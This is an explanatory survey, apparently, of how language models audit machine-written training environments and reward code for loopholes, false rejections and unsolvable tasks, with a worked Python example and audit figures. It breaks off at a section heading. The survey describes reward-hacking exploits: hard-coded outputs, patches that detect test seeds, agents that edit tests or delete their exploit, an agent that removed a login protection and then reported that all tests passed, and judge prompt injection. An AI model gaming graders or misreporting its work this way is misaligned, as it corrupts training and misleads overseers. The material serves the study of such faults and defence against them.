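# Language models as reviewers of machine-written training environments and reward code

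## What is a machine-written training environment, and what can be wrong with it?

Large language models first learn to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. This stage needs very many tasks, each with its own scoring, and language models now write many of the tasks and much of the scoring code. Other language models then check that work for mistakes, because the model being trained learns whatever the scoring wrongly rewards. How far developers can rely on those checks depends on what the tasks consist of and what can be wrong with them.

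*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generated reasoning tasks, describes the learning step in its barest form. Training draws a question, and the model samples several answers. A checking program returns 1 for each answer it judges correct and 0 for the rest. An update then makes the answers that earned 1 more likely and the others less so. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

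$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over all the attempts at that task, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours that attempt. The only information about the task in the formula is the rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including wrong answers.

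If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks therefore have to be hard, but not so hard that the model never succeeds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build such tasks, and several of them wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

### The parts of an environment

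An environment, in the sense used from here on, is a training task together with everything needed to attempt it and score it. (Usage varies. Barber and Denain keep the word for the setting and count the scoring as part of the task.) Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, treat a task as four parts that have to agree with one another:

- The instruction tells the model what to achieve.
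- The workspace is the place where the model acts: files, installed software, tools, perhaps a simulated website.
- The grader turns the outcome into reward. It may be a set of tests, a script or another model, and many papers call it a verifier. Reward code is whatever part of the grader is a program.
- The reference solution is a solution that somebody has accepted as correct and uses as a standard. In software repair tasks it goes by the name of gold patch.

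Many faults are mismatches between parts of an environment. In one task that Tu and colleagues examined, the instruction named a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 hertz. Each part looked fine on its own, and the mismatch had survived several rounds of human review.

People used to write these parts or take them from public code repositories, but models can now write all four. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that creates command-line tasks from little more than the name of a domain. One model agent rewrites a rough idea into a testable instruction with exact file paths and output formats. A second prepares the workspace, a third writes a working solution, which shows that the task is possible, a fourth writes the tests, and a fifth sets time and memory limits. In *Safe and Scalable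 Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), models write both the web task and the program that returns the reward, without manual annotation.

The order of the steps matters. Peng and colleagues warn that tests written after the solution easily overfit to it and reject other valid solutions. To prevent this, their prompt tells the model writing a test to first imagine a lazy student who hands in an empty file or a hard-coded answer, and then an expert who solves the task by a different method. The test should fail the student and pass the expert. In *AutoGym*, a system from Amazon (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a model first drafts a blueprint with a solution path and scoring criteria, and the pipeline builds the workspace around it. The pipeline then computes the right answer by running the solution path in the finished workspace, instead of using a value that the model proposed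 along the way. This protects against unsolvable tasks better than against a grader that checks too little.

### A small example

Suppose a model has written the following environment. The instruction is one sentence: "Write a function `dedupe(items)` that removes duplicate entries from a list and keeps the remaining entries in their original order." The workspace is a folder with Python installed. The reference solution is a single line, `return tuple(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which is correct, since a Python dictionary keeps its keys in order of first appearance. It happens to return a tuple, a close relative of the list that a program cannot modify. The reward code is this:

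```python
def reward(dedupe):
    for items, n in [([3, 1, 3, 2, 1], 3), ([5, 5, 4], 2)]:
        out = dedupe(items)
        if type(out) is not tuple:
            return 0
        if len(out) != n or len(set(out)) != n:
            return 0
    return 1
```

It runs the function on two fixed inputs. Each time it checks that the result is a tuple, that it has the right length and that it contains no repeats. Four possible submissions fare as follows:

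| Body of `dedupe` | Does it do the task? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `return tuple(dict.fromkeys(items))` | Yes (reference solution) | 1 |
| `return list(dict.fromkeys(items))` | Yes | 0 |
| `return tuple(sorted(set(items)))` | No, the original order is lost | 1 |
| `return (3, 1, 2) if len(items) == 5 else (5, 4)` | No, it works for two inputs only | 1 |

The sorted version passes because the grader doesn't check order, although order is half of the instruction. The hard-coded version passes because the two test inputs never change. Adding an order check would stop the sorted version but not the hard-coded one, since its answers to those two inputs are right. To write the hard-coded version, a model has to know the inputs, which it will if the test file is in the workspace. The list version gets no reward, although most programmers would probably write it and the instruction never mentions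 a tuple. Running the reference solution doesn't reveal any of these problems, because it passes.

The unstated tuple has a real counterpart in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from open-source Python projects that OpenAI had experts screen in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a code-diagram tool read type hints. The task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so many valid repairs fail before the tests have checked anything.

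If the model makes four attempts at the example task, three of them correct functions that return a list and one a wrong function that returns the sorted tuple, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The formula then gives the three correct programs an advantage of −0.58 each and the wrong one +1.73, so the update makes the only wrong program more likely. Neither fault would have caused this alone. Without the tuple check, for example, all four attempts would earn 1 and the model would learn nothing from the step.

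### Kinds of fault and what they teach

A *loophole* is a fault that lets wrong or missing work earn reward, and an *exploit* is a specific attempt that earns reward through one. The missing order check and the fixed inputs are loopholes; the third and fourth programs in the table are exploits. *Reward hacking* means earning reward without doing the task as intended, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) defines it similarly. The definition does not require the model to break a rule or to understand that it did anything wrong. In tests of finished models, NIST, the US standards institute, also judges behavior by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the prompt forbade.

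*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives clear evidence that loopholes teach reward hacking. The researchers gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound toy trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfies a grader that only compares labels. To test whether the grader caused this, the researchers trained two copies of one model in the same way except for the grader. One grader only checked labels, while the other also renamed the trains so that a list of names would fail. Listing names became more common under the first grader and stayed near zero under the second.

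The damage a loophole does depends on how easily the model finds it and what behaviour the exploit replaces. For *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small models on decimal sums with deliberately faulty graders. One grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model began its answers with "Certainly!" and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving too early because reward no longer depended on getting the sum right. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python", and the model trained with it learned to write something that looked like code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the share of sums this model solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 64.3% in the "Certainly" run and 85.6% with a sound grader. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur,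 and a loophole that few early attempts hit could still lead to collapse.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It studies naturally weak tests, rather than planted triggers, in a preregistered comparison on simple Python problems. The average effect on held-out problems was bounded, and the model trained on the leaky tests still improved on its starting point. But the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and the paper limits its claims to that scale. A larger model in a longer run has more chances to find weaknesses in the tests.

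A *false rejection* is the opposite fault, in which the grader rejects correct work, such as the list version of `dedupe`. In the sums experiment, false rejections mostly slowed learning. When the grader rejected correct answers in one format, the model dropped that format and still learned arithmetic. A model trained on `dedupe` would presumably learn a harmless preference for tuples if some of its correct attempts returned one. False rejections can do more harm, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the final score was 51.82 with naturally occurring false rejections and 54.46 after the researchers corrected them.

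Models that write graders seem especially prone to this fault. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks and ran each grader on hidden valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the graders accepted 21 to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid ones. In the records analysed more closely, around nine in ten false rejections came from graders that rejected everything. In a banking task, for example, GPT-6 Astra's grader rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out one harmless lookup. The models in this experiment had no reference solution to test their graders on. A pipeline like that of Peng and colleagues produces one, and running a grader on it once would expose a grader that rejects everything, but not the tuple check.

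*Unsolvable tasks* are a separate problem, because no honest attempt can succeed. If the `dedupe` instruction asked for the original order and the grader required sorted order, no program could satisfy both on the input `[3, 1, 3, 2, 1]`. Often such a task teaches nothing, since every attempt earns 0. If an exploit exists, however, every rewarded attempt is a cheat. A rare cheat also has a large weight in training, since the GRPO formula gives a single success among 64 attempts an advantage of about 7.9. That single success would also satisfy the rule of thumb of one success in 64, so a filter on pass rates can classify a task that only cheating solves as usefully hard.

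*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) studies tasks whose description and tests contradict each other, and reports that coding agents rarely point out the conflict. Instead, the agents edit the tests or hard-code the expected output. One agent removed a login protection that the task explicitly told it to keep, then reported that all tests passed. Anthropic reports that environments that allow cheating, and environments that are impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in its models. This is the company's interpretation of its own largely unpublished training data, but Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, and in simulations the model attacked outside systems to complete its tasks.

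A *misconfigured workspace* can make a sound task unsolvable, for example because software is missing or a path is wrong. According to *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), fewer than half the tasks in one batch of raw model-written web environments could be completed, and training on them went poorly because many failures came from the environment rather than the model. A misconfigured workspace can also give away the answer, even when the instruction and tests contain no errors. NIST describes coding agents that searched a project's version history and found information about the later state of the code they were supposed to repair.

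Auditors often sort faults differently. Tu and colleagues group them by the part of the environment where they occur, with 14 subcategories. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* distinguishes overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. These schemes help whoever repairs the faults. For training, it is more useful to distinguish faults that reward incorrect work from faults that withhold reward for correct work, though a single `dedupe` grader can have both.

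### Generator, reviewer and trained model

The *generator* is the model that wrote the environment or its reward code. The *reviewer* is the model that checks the environment for faults. The *trained model* is the one that learns from the reward. One model family (models from one developer that share much of their data and training) may fill all three roles. For example, a developer's current model may write an environment, a second copy may review it, and the successor may train on it. In AutoGym, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, from the same family, was the main test subject. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) goes further by using a single model both to solve programming problems and to write tests for its own candidate programs. It checks whether each test is sound against a known correct solution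 rather than relying on the model's own judgment.

Human experts would be the natural reviewers, but there are too many environments. To produce SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts read each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 readings in all, and its later audit still found tests in the selected set that reject correct solutions. For a successor benchmark, it assigned five engineers to each of the 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue lists one synthetic collection of 10,000 tasks, which would take 30,000 readings at three readers per task. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A second model is the obvious substitute. It can compare the instruction, workspace, grader and reference solution, and run the code if it has the tools. It can also do this cheaply. Tu and colleagues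 had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15.

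## How does a language model look for faults in an environment?

Model reviewers look for faults in five main ways. They read the environment's files, attack the task, compare passing attempts with the reference solution, feed the grader deliberately wrong outputs, or read the record of what a model did during an attempt. A model can read the files before anyone has run anything. The other methods need a working environment or attempts to examine, but most of them produce evidence that someone else can check by rerunning it.

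### Reading the instruction against the reward code

BenchGuard, built by Tu and colleagues, puts the instruction, reference solution, grader and workspace configuration into a single prompt and takes the model through them in a fixed order. The model works out what output the instruction asks for, checks that the reference solution computes it, and checks that the grader measures the same thing. Then it looks for missing or contradictory requirements, wrong paths and missing software. Finally, it combines findings that a single repair would remove into one. Ordinary scripts run some fixed checks alongside the model.

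The model outputs a list of findings. Each has a category, a severity, the place in the files that supports it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. The confidence is the model's uncalibrated estimate, so a person still has to judge each finding.

A language model that reads through a task is good at catching choices the task's author made but didn't write down. In one bioinformatics task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models that Tu and colleagues tried flagged this, but the experts who had reviewed the task did not. In another task, the grader looked for drug names, while the instruction asked for SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures. In the `dedupe` example, a reviewer that compares the one-sentence instruction with the reward code should notice that the code doesn't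 check the order and that the instruction doesn't ask for a tuple.

Faults that depend on the conventions of a particular field are harder for models to find. All five models missed an ambiguous "frequency ratio" in one question. Having a model read the tasks is cheap. Auditing 50 tasks cost $0.53 with Gemini 3.0 Flash and $5.98 with Claude Opus 4.6, or about 1 to 12 cents a task.

One risk of showing the reviewer everything at once is that a wrong test can colour its reading of the instruction. Biyani and Dvijotham avoid this by hiding the tests from the model that interprets the task. In their system, SpecGuard, one agent reads the description and the existing code, then writes down the intended behaviour in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, with orders not to repair or judge them. A third writes a connector, which feeds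 the inputs from the tests into the specification. Lean then checks a proof of this statement:

$$\neg \exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}(f) \land \mathrm{Test}(f)$$

In words, no program $f$ can satisfy both the specification and the tests. The proof is easy because the specification is a program and the tests specify concrete values, so Lean only has to compute whether they disagree. Anyone can recheck the proof without trusting the models. However, Lean can't check whether the two translations are faithful to the original description and tests. Biyani and Dvijotham traced 69% of the 99 wrong verdicts they examined to the connector and none to the proof checking.

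SpecGuard returns "conflict", "no conflict" or "inconclusive". It handles behaviour that can be described as an input and a resulting value, but not, for example, several processes running at once. Biyani and Dvijotham tried it on SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had deliberately falsified. Where the description settled the behaviour in question, SpecGuard proved the conflict in 63 to 69% of runs for the simpler kinds of behaviour, 25% when the behaviour depended on data that the tests load first, and 18% when the specification needed a complicated algorithm. It cost an average of $0.26 a task with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $0.84 for an agent that read the code and tests and took a majority vote over five opinions.

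The larger limitation is that the method only finds contradictions. A grader that checks too little doesn't contradict the instruction, since a correct program satisfies both. So SpecGuard would not notice that `dedupe` lacks an order check, and it would catch the tuple only if its specification said that the result must be a list.

### Attacking the task

An attacking reviewer tries to earn the reward without doing the work. It may see only what the trained model would see, or it may also see the grader's source code. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an attacker that audits benchmarks with access to the grader's source code. BenchJack gives a coding agent (Claude Code in the paper's experiments) the benchmark's whole repository and leads it through three stages.

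During reconnaissance, the agent finds the scripts that start the scoring, the files with the expected answers, and every point where something the acting model controls reaches the grader. It then scans for eight kinds of flaw. Ordinary code-analysis tools help, since a simple search can find every call to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The agent records each flaw in a ledger, with the affected tasks, the severity and an explanation. In the last stage, it writes a script that runs the benchmark and tries to score as high as possible without solving any of the tasks.

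Wang and colleagues illustrate the eight kinds of flaw with cases from real benchmarks:

| Flaw | Benchmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share a workspace | SWE-bench Verified | The test program automatically loads a short file that the agent left behind, and the file marks every test as passed |
| Answers within reach | NetArena | The public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
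| Grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench | A submitted answer can replace the function that compares answers |
| Agent's text goes straight into a model judge's prompt | WebArena | The answer can tell the judge to mark it correct |
| Loose text matching | WebArena | One answer listing the numbers 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" passes on many tasks |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench | A crash during scoring doesn't count as a failure |
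| Grader trusts files that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE | The agent can write the reward file in advance |
| Unnecessary permissions | AgentBench | The agent's container can control the host machine's other containers |

The final script must start the benchmark through the official entry point, leave the grader unchanged beforehand, and use only information and actions available to a model during a run. A separate prompt checks that the script follows these rules. Without them, the attacker could edit the grader before the start, which would not show what a trained model could do. The attacker has to produce a working script because a score is easy to verify, unlike a written finding.

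Most of the flaws that BenchJack reported affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Flaws that affect every task are especially relevant to generated environments, because a pipeline that builds thousands of tasks around the same scoring system repeats that system's flaws in all of them.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared attacks made without seeing the tests to attacks made with the tests in view, generally giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt of each kind per task. On two sets of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science, only the attacker that had read the grader succeeded. For a task that required decoding data stored in DNA, its exploit instead regenerated the expected text, which the grader produced from a fixed random seed. In a set of software repair tasks, one attack produced a security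 option that rejects only the two untrusted arguments that appear in the tests.

A successful blind attack is probably more worrying than one that relied on the source, since the model being trained can't see the source either. A failed blind attack is only weak reassurance, because a model makes many attempts during training, and a lucky one can teach it what the attacker would have learned from the source. The result also depends on the attacker's skill. With the same prompt, Sonnet 5.5 broke more than twice as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as the older Sonnet 4.

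Attackers do not look for false rejections, and a false rejection can even keep them from finding a loophole. On `dedupe`, an attacker that cannot see the reward code might submit `list(set(items))` and get no reward because of the tuple check, while one that can see the code could write the hard-coded version immediately.

### Comparing a passing attempt with the reference solution

When an attack passes the grader, the submission may still be correct. Rajan's attacker was told to write wrong patches but often wrote correct ones. When the prompt left out the reference solution, 28 of the 91 patches that passed still matched it, apart from trivial differences in the text. The attacker named one of them "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the proper repair, though the attacker may also have remembered some of these fixes from public code.

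The audit covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and has four steps:

1. The attacker receives the bug report, the tests that a repair must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, with a warning that this is the fix it must not submit. It proposes up to three patches and rates its confidence in each. Patches with a rating of at least 7 out of 10 run against the tests in the task's own container.
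2. A script compares the text of each passing patch with the reference solution. It ignores spacing, comments and the difference between `return None` and `return`. Patches that match drop out, because they are correct repairs.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the bug report, the reference solution and the remaining patches without labels. It writes a probe, which is a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It also marks which of these inputs the bug report describes.
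4. The probe runs twice on the reference solution and once on each patch. Inputs on which the reference gives two different results, for example because of randomness, don't count. A patch that differs from the reference on any other input is an exploit.

The last step is an *execution check*, which tests a claim by running the code instead of asking a model to judge it. Of the 25 patches from Sonnet 4 that passed the tests, the text comparison removed 5 and the probes cleared another 2. One of the remaining 18 looks up which functions have called it and behaves correctly only if it finds the names of two tests.

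Rajan also applied the comparison to attempts that a model had already trained on. SWE-smith is a collection of repair tasks made by inserting bugs into working code, so undoing the insertion gives the reference solution. Its makers had released 5,016 attempts that passed their tests and were used to train a coding model. Rajan extracted patches from 3,973 of them, and 280 of these patches matched the text of the reference solution. Rajan then probed one of the remaining patches per task in 12 code repositories. One patch checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

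Many differences in this larger set were harmless, such as a different order or format. A model therefore reviewed every patch that differed from the reference on an input from the bug report. The model could clear a patch or mark it as uncertain, but it could not flag a patch that the probe had found to match the reference. The probes cost $45.88, or about 5 cents a patch. The execution checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36, most of it for three runs of the attacker.

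This method depends on the quality of its reference solution and its probes. A patch may differ from the reference because it is another valid repair, so the audit separates inputs that the bug report describes from the rest. In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the patch followed the model-written bug report more closely than the reference did. Probes can also miss a difference, since 6 to 12 inputs can't establish that two programs always agree. Because the comparison starts from passing attempts, it can't detect correct work that the grader has rejected.

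The hard-coded `dedupe` program agrees with the reference on both of the grader's inputs, so exposing it takes a new input such as `[7, 7]`. The list version does what the instruction asks, but if the grader had accepted it, the probe could have flagged that too, because a list never equals a tuple in Python.

### Corrupting the reference's outputs

Another way to test a grader is to skip the attempts and give it outputs known to be wrong. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and each altered output is a mutant. Rajan tried it on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where models submit results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan made 780 mutants without a language model, by scaling the reference outputs, adding noise, inserting infinite or undefined values, shuffling rows, filling in constants or cutting off the end, and then ran them through the real graders.

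Thirty-five graders accepted no clearly wrong output beyond their stated precision. Four accepted outputs with larger errors than their stated precision allowed. One of these four passed a map of magnetic susceptibility after the procedure had multiplied it by 1.34. A fifth grader was also too loose. It checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when every location in the table was undefined.

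The one-shot attacks had failed against all five of these graders. Rajan also ran a more persistent attacker, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, which had an hour per task and had to try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests. It finished four of the five tasks and scored 0 on each of those four. The methods find different faults because an attacker looks for a shortcut, and a loose tolerance often doesn't offer one. For example, a model has to produce a good map before it can submit one that is 34% too strong. A grader with a loose tolerance is therefore more likely to reward inaccurate work than to teach cheating, though rewarding inaccurate work still sends training in the wrong direction.

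Mutation is particularly easy to apply to `dedupe`. Suppose the reviewer makes the same change to the reference's output on both test inputs. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2, 1]`, the results look like this:

| Change | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | `(3, 1, 2)` | 1 |
| Reverse the order | `(2, 1, 3)` | 1 |
| Multiply by ten | `(30, 10, 20)` | 1 |
| Cut off the last entry | `(3, 1)` | 0 |
| Set every entry to zero | `(0, 0, 0)` | 0 |

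Reversing the order of the entries shows that the grader doesn't check order. Multiplying the entries by ten shows a worse fault, which is that the grader never checks whether entries come from the input list. A reviewer thinking only about duplicates and order could easily overlook this.

To use mutation, a reviewer needs a reference output and has to decide which changes make it wrong. Multiplying a map by 1.001 may be harmless, and Rajan left the susceptibility grader unrepaired because a specialist has to decide how much error the task should allow. Mutation can show that a grader rejects correct work only if the reviewer also includes changes that shouldn't matter, such as turning the tuple into a list.

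Human labels can show both when a grader accepts wrong work and when it rejects correct work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which models carry out errands on a simulated phone. The benchmark's grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of reference actions. Recipients and other fixed details must match exactly, while a model judges free text against a rubric. The grader also checks the timing and order of actions where they matter, but it doesn't limit how much the model being tested looks around the phone.

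Froger and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with human labels on 450 runs. The two agreed on 98% of the runs, and 99% of those the grader passed were real successes. A language model that judged the runs without this structure agreed with the labels on 72%, and 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. Real runs contain errors that no standard list of corruptions includes, but someone has to label the runs, and a rare exploit may not occur in a sample of 450.

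Gaia2 also tests the acting model by perturbing the workspace with random tool failures, changes to how tools are called, and irrelevant events such as spam emails. The perturbed tasks can use the same reference actions because the grader checks what changed on the phone, not the exact steps taken.

### Reading transcripts of attempts

A transcript records the commands a model ran during an attempt, the files it changed, the results it got and sometimes its reasoning. It can reveal faults that are hard to see in the environment's files. In an optional version of BenchGuard, Tu and colleagues add a model's program, its score and the grader's log to the prompt. The reviewer may then see, for example, that the grader rejected a correct result only because its entries were in a different order. On one benchmark, adding this material raised the number of confirmed faults that GPT-5.4 found from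 7 to 10 out of 12 and increased the cost for 102 tasks from $2.71 to $3.10. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully identified no more faults than before, and on a second benchmark the results were mixed.

Researchers disagree about how well models recognise cheating in transcripts. Biyani and Dvijotham cite earlier work in which model judges recognised it effectively, but found that judges had much more trouble telling that a task was broken before any attempt had been made. Wang and colleagues cite other studies to argue that such detectors are easily fooled and unreliable. Both may be right about different cases, since an agent that overwrites a test file leaves an obvious trace, while a subtly wrong solution may look like honest work. Wang and colleagues also mention a model, described in an Anthropic report, that deleted its exploit after using it. Even a good detector catches cheating only after it has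 happened, and a developer has to pay to have every transcript read.

A transcript for `dedupe` might show the model opening the test file and copying the two answers, or several sensible list-returning programs all scoring 0. The sorted version would be harder to interpret, because a model that forgot about the order would produce much the same transcript.

Asking the acting model to declare when it cheats takes less work, but part of Rajan's audit shows that these declarations can be wrong. For a set of tasks called R2E-Gym, Rajan had kept only excerpts of the attacker's files and therefore had to classify the exploits by the strategy the attacker declared. Several had names such as "hardcode_writelines_fix", but the strategy described did the same thing as the reference solution. The attacker, which had been told to cheat, had labelled correct work as cheating.

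A model in training has an incentive not to confess if confessing lowers its reward. The coding agent that removed a login protection, for instance, then reported that all tests passed. Declarations may still help decide which attempts to inspect first, but an execution check is a better way to decide whether the grader has a fault.

### Review steps inside generation pipelines

Pipelines in which models write environments usually include some checks, most commonly running a solution, as in AutoGym and Peng and colleagues' command-line pipeline. This catches impossible tasks and broken workspaces, but it doesn't show whether a wrong solution would also pass. Peng and colleagues also prompt the model to imagine how a lazy student might exploit the task, but imagining an exploit is weaker evidence than running one.

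Rajan notes the same imbalance in published pipelines that add tests to existing tasks. These pipelines already run each new test on the reference solution. Two other checks changed Rajan's results: whether the supposed exploit was actually wrong, and whether the new test failed on it.

In Froger and colleagues' Gaia2, language models write most of the phones' contents, including contacts, messages, emails and calendar entries, while people write the tasks. During generation, each app looks up what already exists, so an email can refer only to people in the contact list. Nothing yet checks that message times fit the calendar or that a mentioned photo exists. A task that depends on a missing photo could be unsolvable.

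The human-written tasks go through more review. The software rejects a task if, for example, one of its events has no connection to the user's request. Other annotators then validate the task independently in several rounds, and a baseline model attempts it to establish how hard it is.

As another inexpensive check, Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders run an agent that submits nothing and treat any score above zero as a fault. Tu and colleagues propose adding a reviewer to the generation pipeline that reads each task. This would cost a few cents a task, which is affordable for most training sets.

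The reading reviewer is the only one of these additions likely to help with `dedupe`. The reference solution for `dedupe` passes, and a function that returns nothing earns 0. A baseline model's pass rate could look normal even if all of its passing programs were wrong.

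## How many faulty environments have model reviews found?

Published audits have found loopholes in anywhere from 1.5% to 58% of tasks, and the strongest attackers have broken nearly every task in some collections. Much of the spread comes from differences in which model attacked, what it could see, how many tries it had, and what the auditors accepted as proof. When researchers instead checked ordinary attempts that had already earned reward, they judged 2 to 7% of them wrong.

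### What attackers got past the tests

In the table below, a task counts as broken if a model told to cheat earned the reward and the auditors then confirmed that its work was wrong. Rajan audited the tasks in the first eight rows. The last two rows come from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which relied on a model judge and a manual check of 49 environments.

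| Tasks | Attacker | Broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 22.4% |
| The same 49 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29 and 28 | 57.8% |
| The same 49 | Sonnet 5.5 without the reference solution, three runs | 14, 18 and 15 | 32.0% |
| R2E-Gym, 16 tasks | Sonnet 4 | 2 to 4 | 13 to 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, 100 tasks | Sonnet 5.5 | 23 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, 112 tasks | Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 8.0% |
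| Terminal-Bench 4.1, 62 tasks | Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, 67 tasks | Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Five collections of command-line tasks, 1,860 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 409 (disputed) | 22% |
| Of these, Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | The same three | 47 (disputed) | 53% |

The stronger attacker raised the rate on the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 22.4% to 57.8%. Hiding the reference solution from Sonnet 5.5 lowered the rate to 32.0%, probably because the reference shows where the bug is and what a correct repair does. The lower figure is closer to training conditions, since a model in training doesn't get the reference, although the attacker could still see the tests it had to pass.

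The 49 tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, because Rajan took the first 50 in the dataset rather than a random sample, then dropped one whose reference solution failed in the test setup. The rate also depends on which differences from the reference matter and how repeated runs are combined. Counting only mistakes on inputs that the bug report describes lowers it to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Counting a task as broken if any of Sonnet 5.5's three runs broke it gives a rate of 71%.

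SWE-bench Pro V2 is a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set of software tasks. Its maintainers fixed or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks, which took 404 engineer-hours. Sonnet 5.5 still got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the probes were inconclusive about whether it was wrong, so the count for Sonnet 5.5 could be as high as 58.

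The two newest Terminal-Bench sets resisted attacks much better. In one of the few successful attacks, Sonnet 5.5 got a false Lean proof accepted by switching off the check that makes Lean proofs trustworthy. Even the more persistent attacker failed on all 61 science tasks it finished.

### Three counts of the same attacks

The figures of 409 and 47 conflict with those in two other papers about the same attacks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) released the recorded attempts as a dataset with 331 broken environments. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 323. All three papers share several authors and report the same total of 3,632 successful exploits by the same three models.

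| Source | Broken environments | In SETA | In the other four collections | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The other four collections are Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two sets related to them.

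Bercovich and colleagues first ran more than 40,000 attempts with a prompt that told the models to look for ways to pass without solving the task. They found at least one apparent exploit in 395 tasks. A more thorough second round on those tasks, followed by spot checks and automatic classification, confirmed 331.

Zhong and colleagues divide by 1,968 tasks, while Zeng and colleagues divide by 1,860 because they leave out 108 duplicates. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another set shares 20.

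Duplicates can't explain the rise to 409 broken environments, because removing them can only lower a count. Even if every duplicate counted separately, Bercovich and colleagues would have only 348. Counting all the candidates from their first round gives 395, still too few. A looser definition of an exploit doesn't explain the rise either, since it should also have raised the number of exploits, and that number stayed at 3,632. The definition was already broad, since *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which works with the same data, notes that it includes "non-serious" hacks as well as serious exploits.

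All 86 additional environments are outside SETA, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain where they come from. They may have counted environments by a different rule, or included more attacks without updating the total number of exploits. Until someone explains the difference, 331 (17.8% of the 1,860 tasks) is the better figure because a public dataset supports it.

For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the dataset supports a count of 14 of 89 tasks, or 16%, rather than 53%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the maintainers later changed 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, but that number doesn't separate loopholes from other faults, so it doesn't settle which figure is right.

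### How much depends on the attacker

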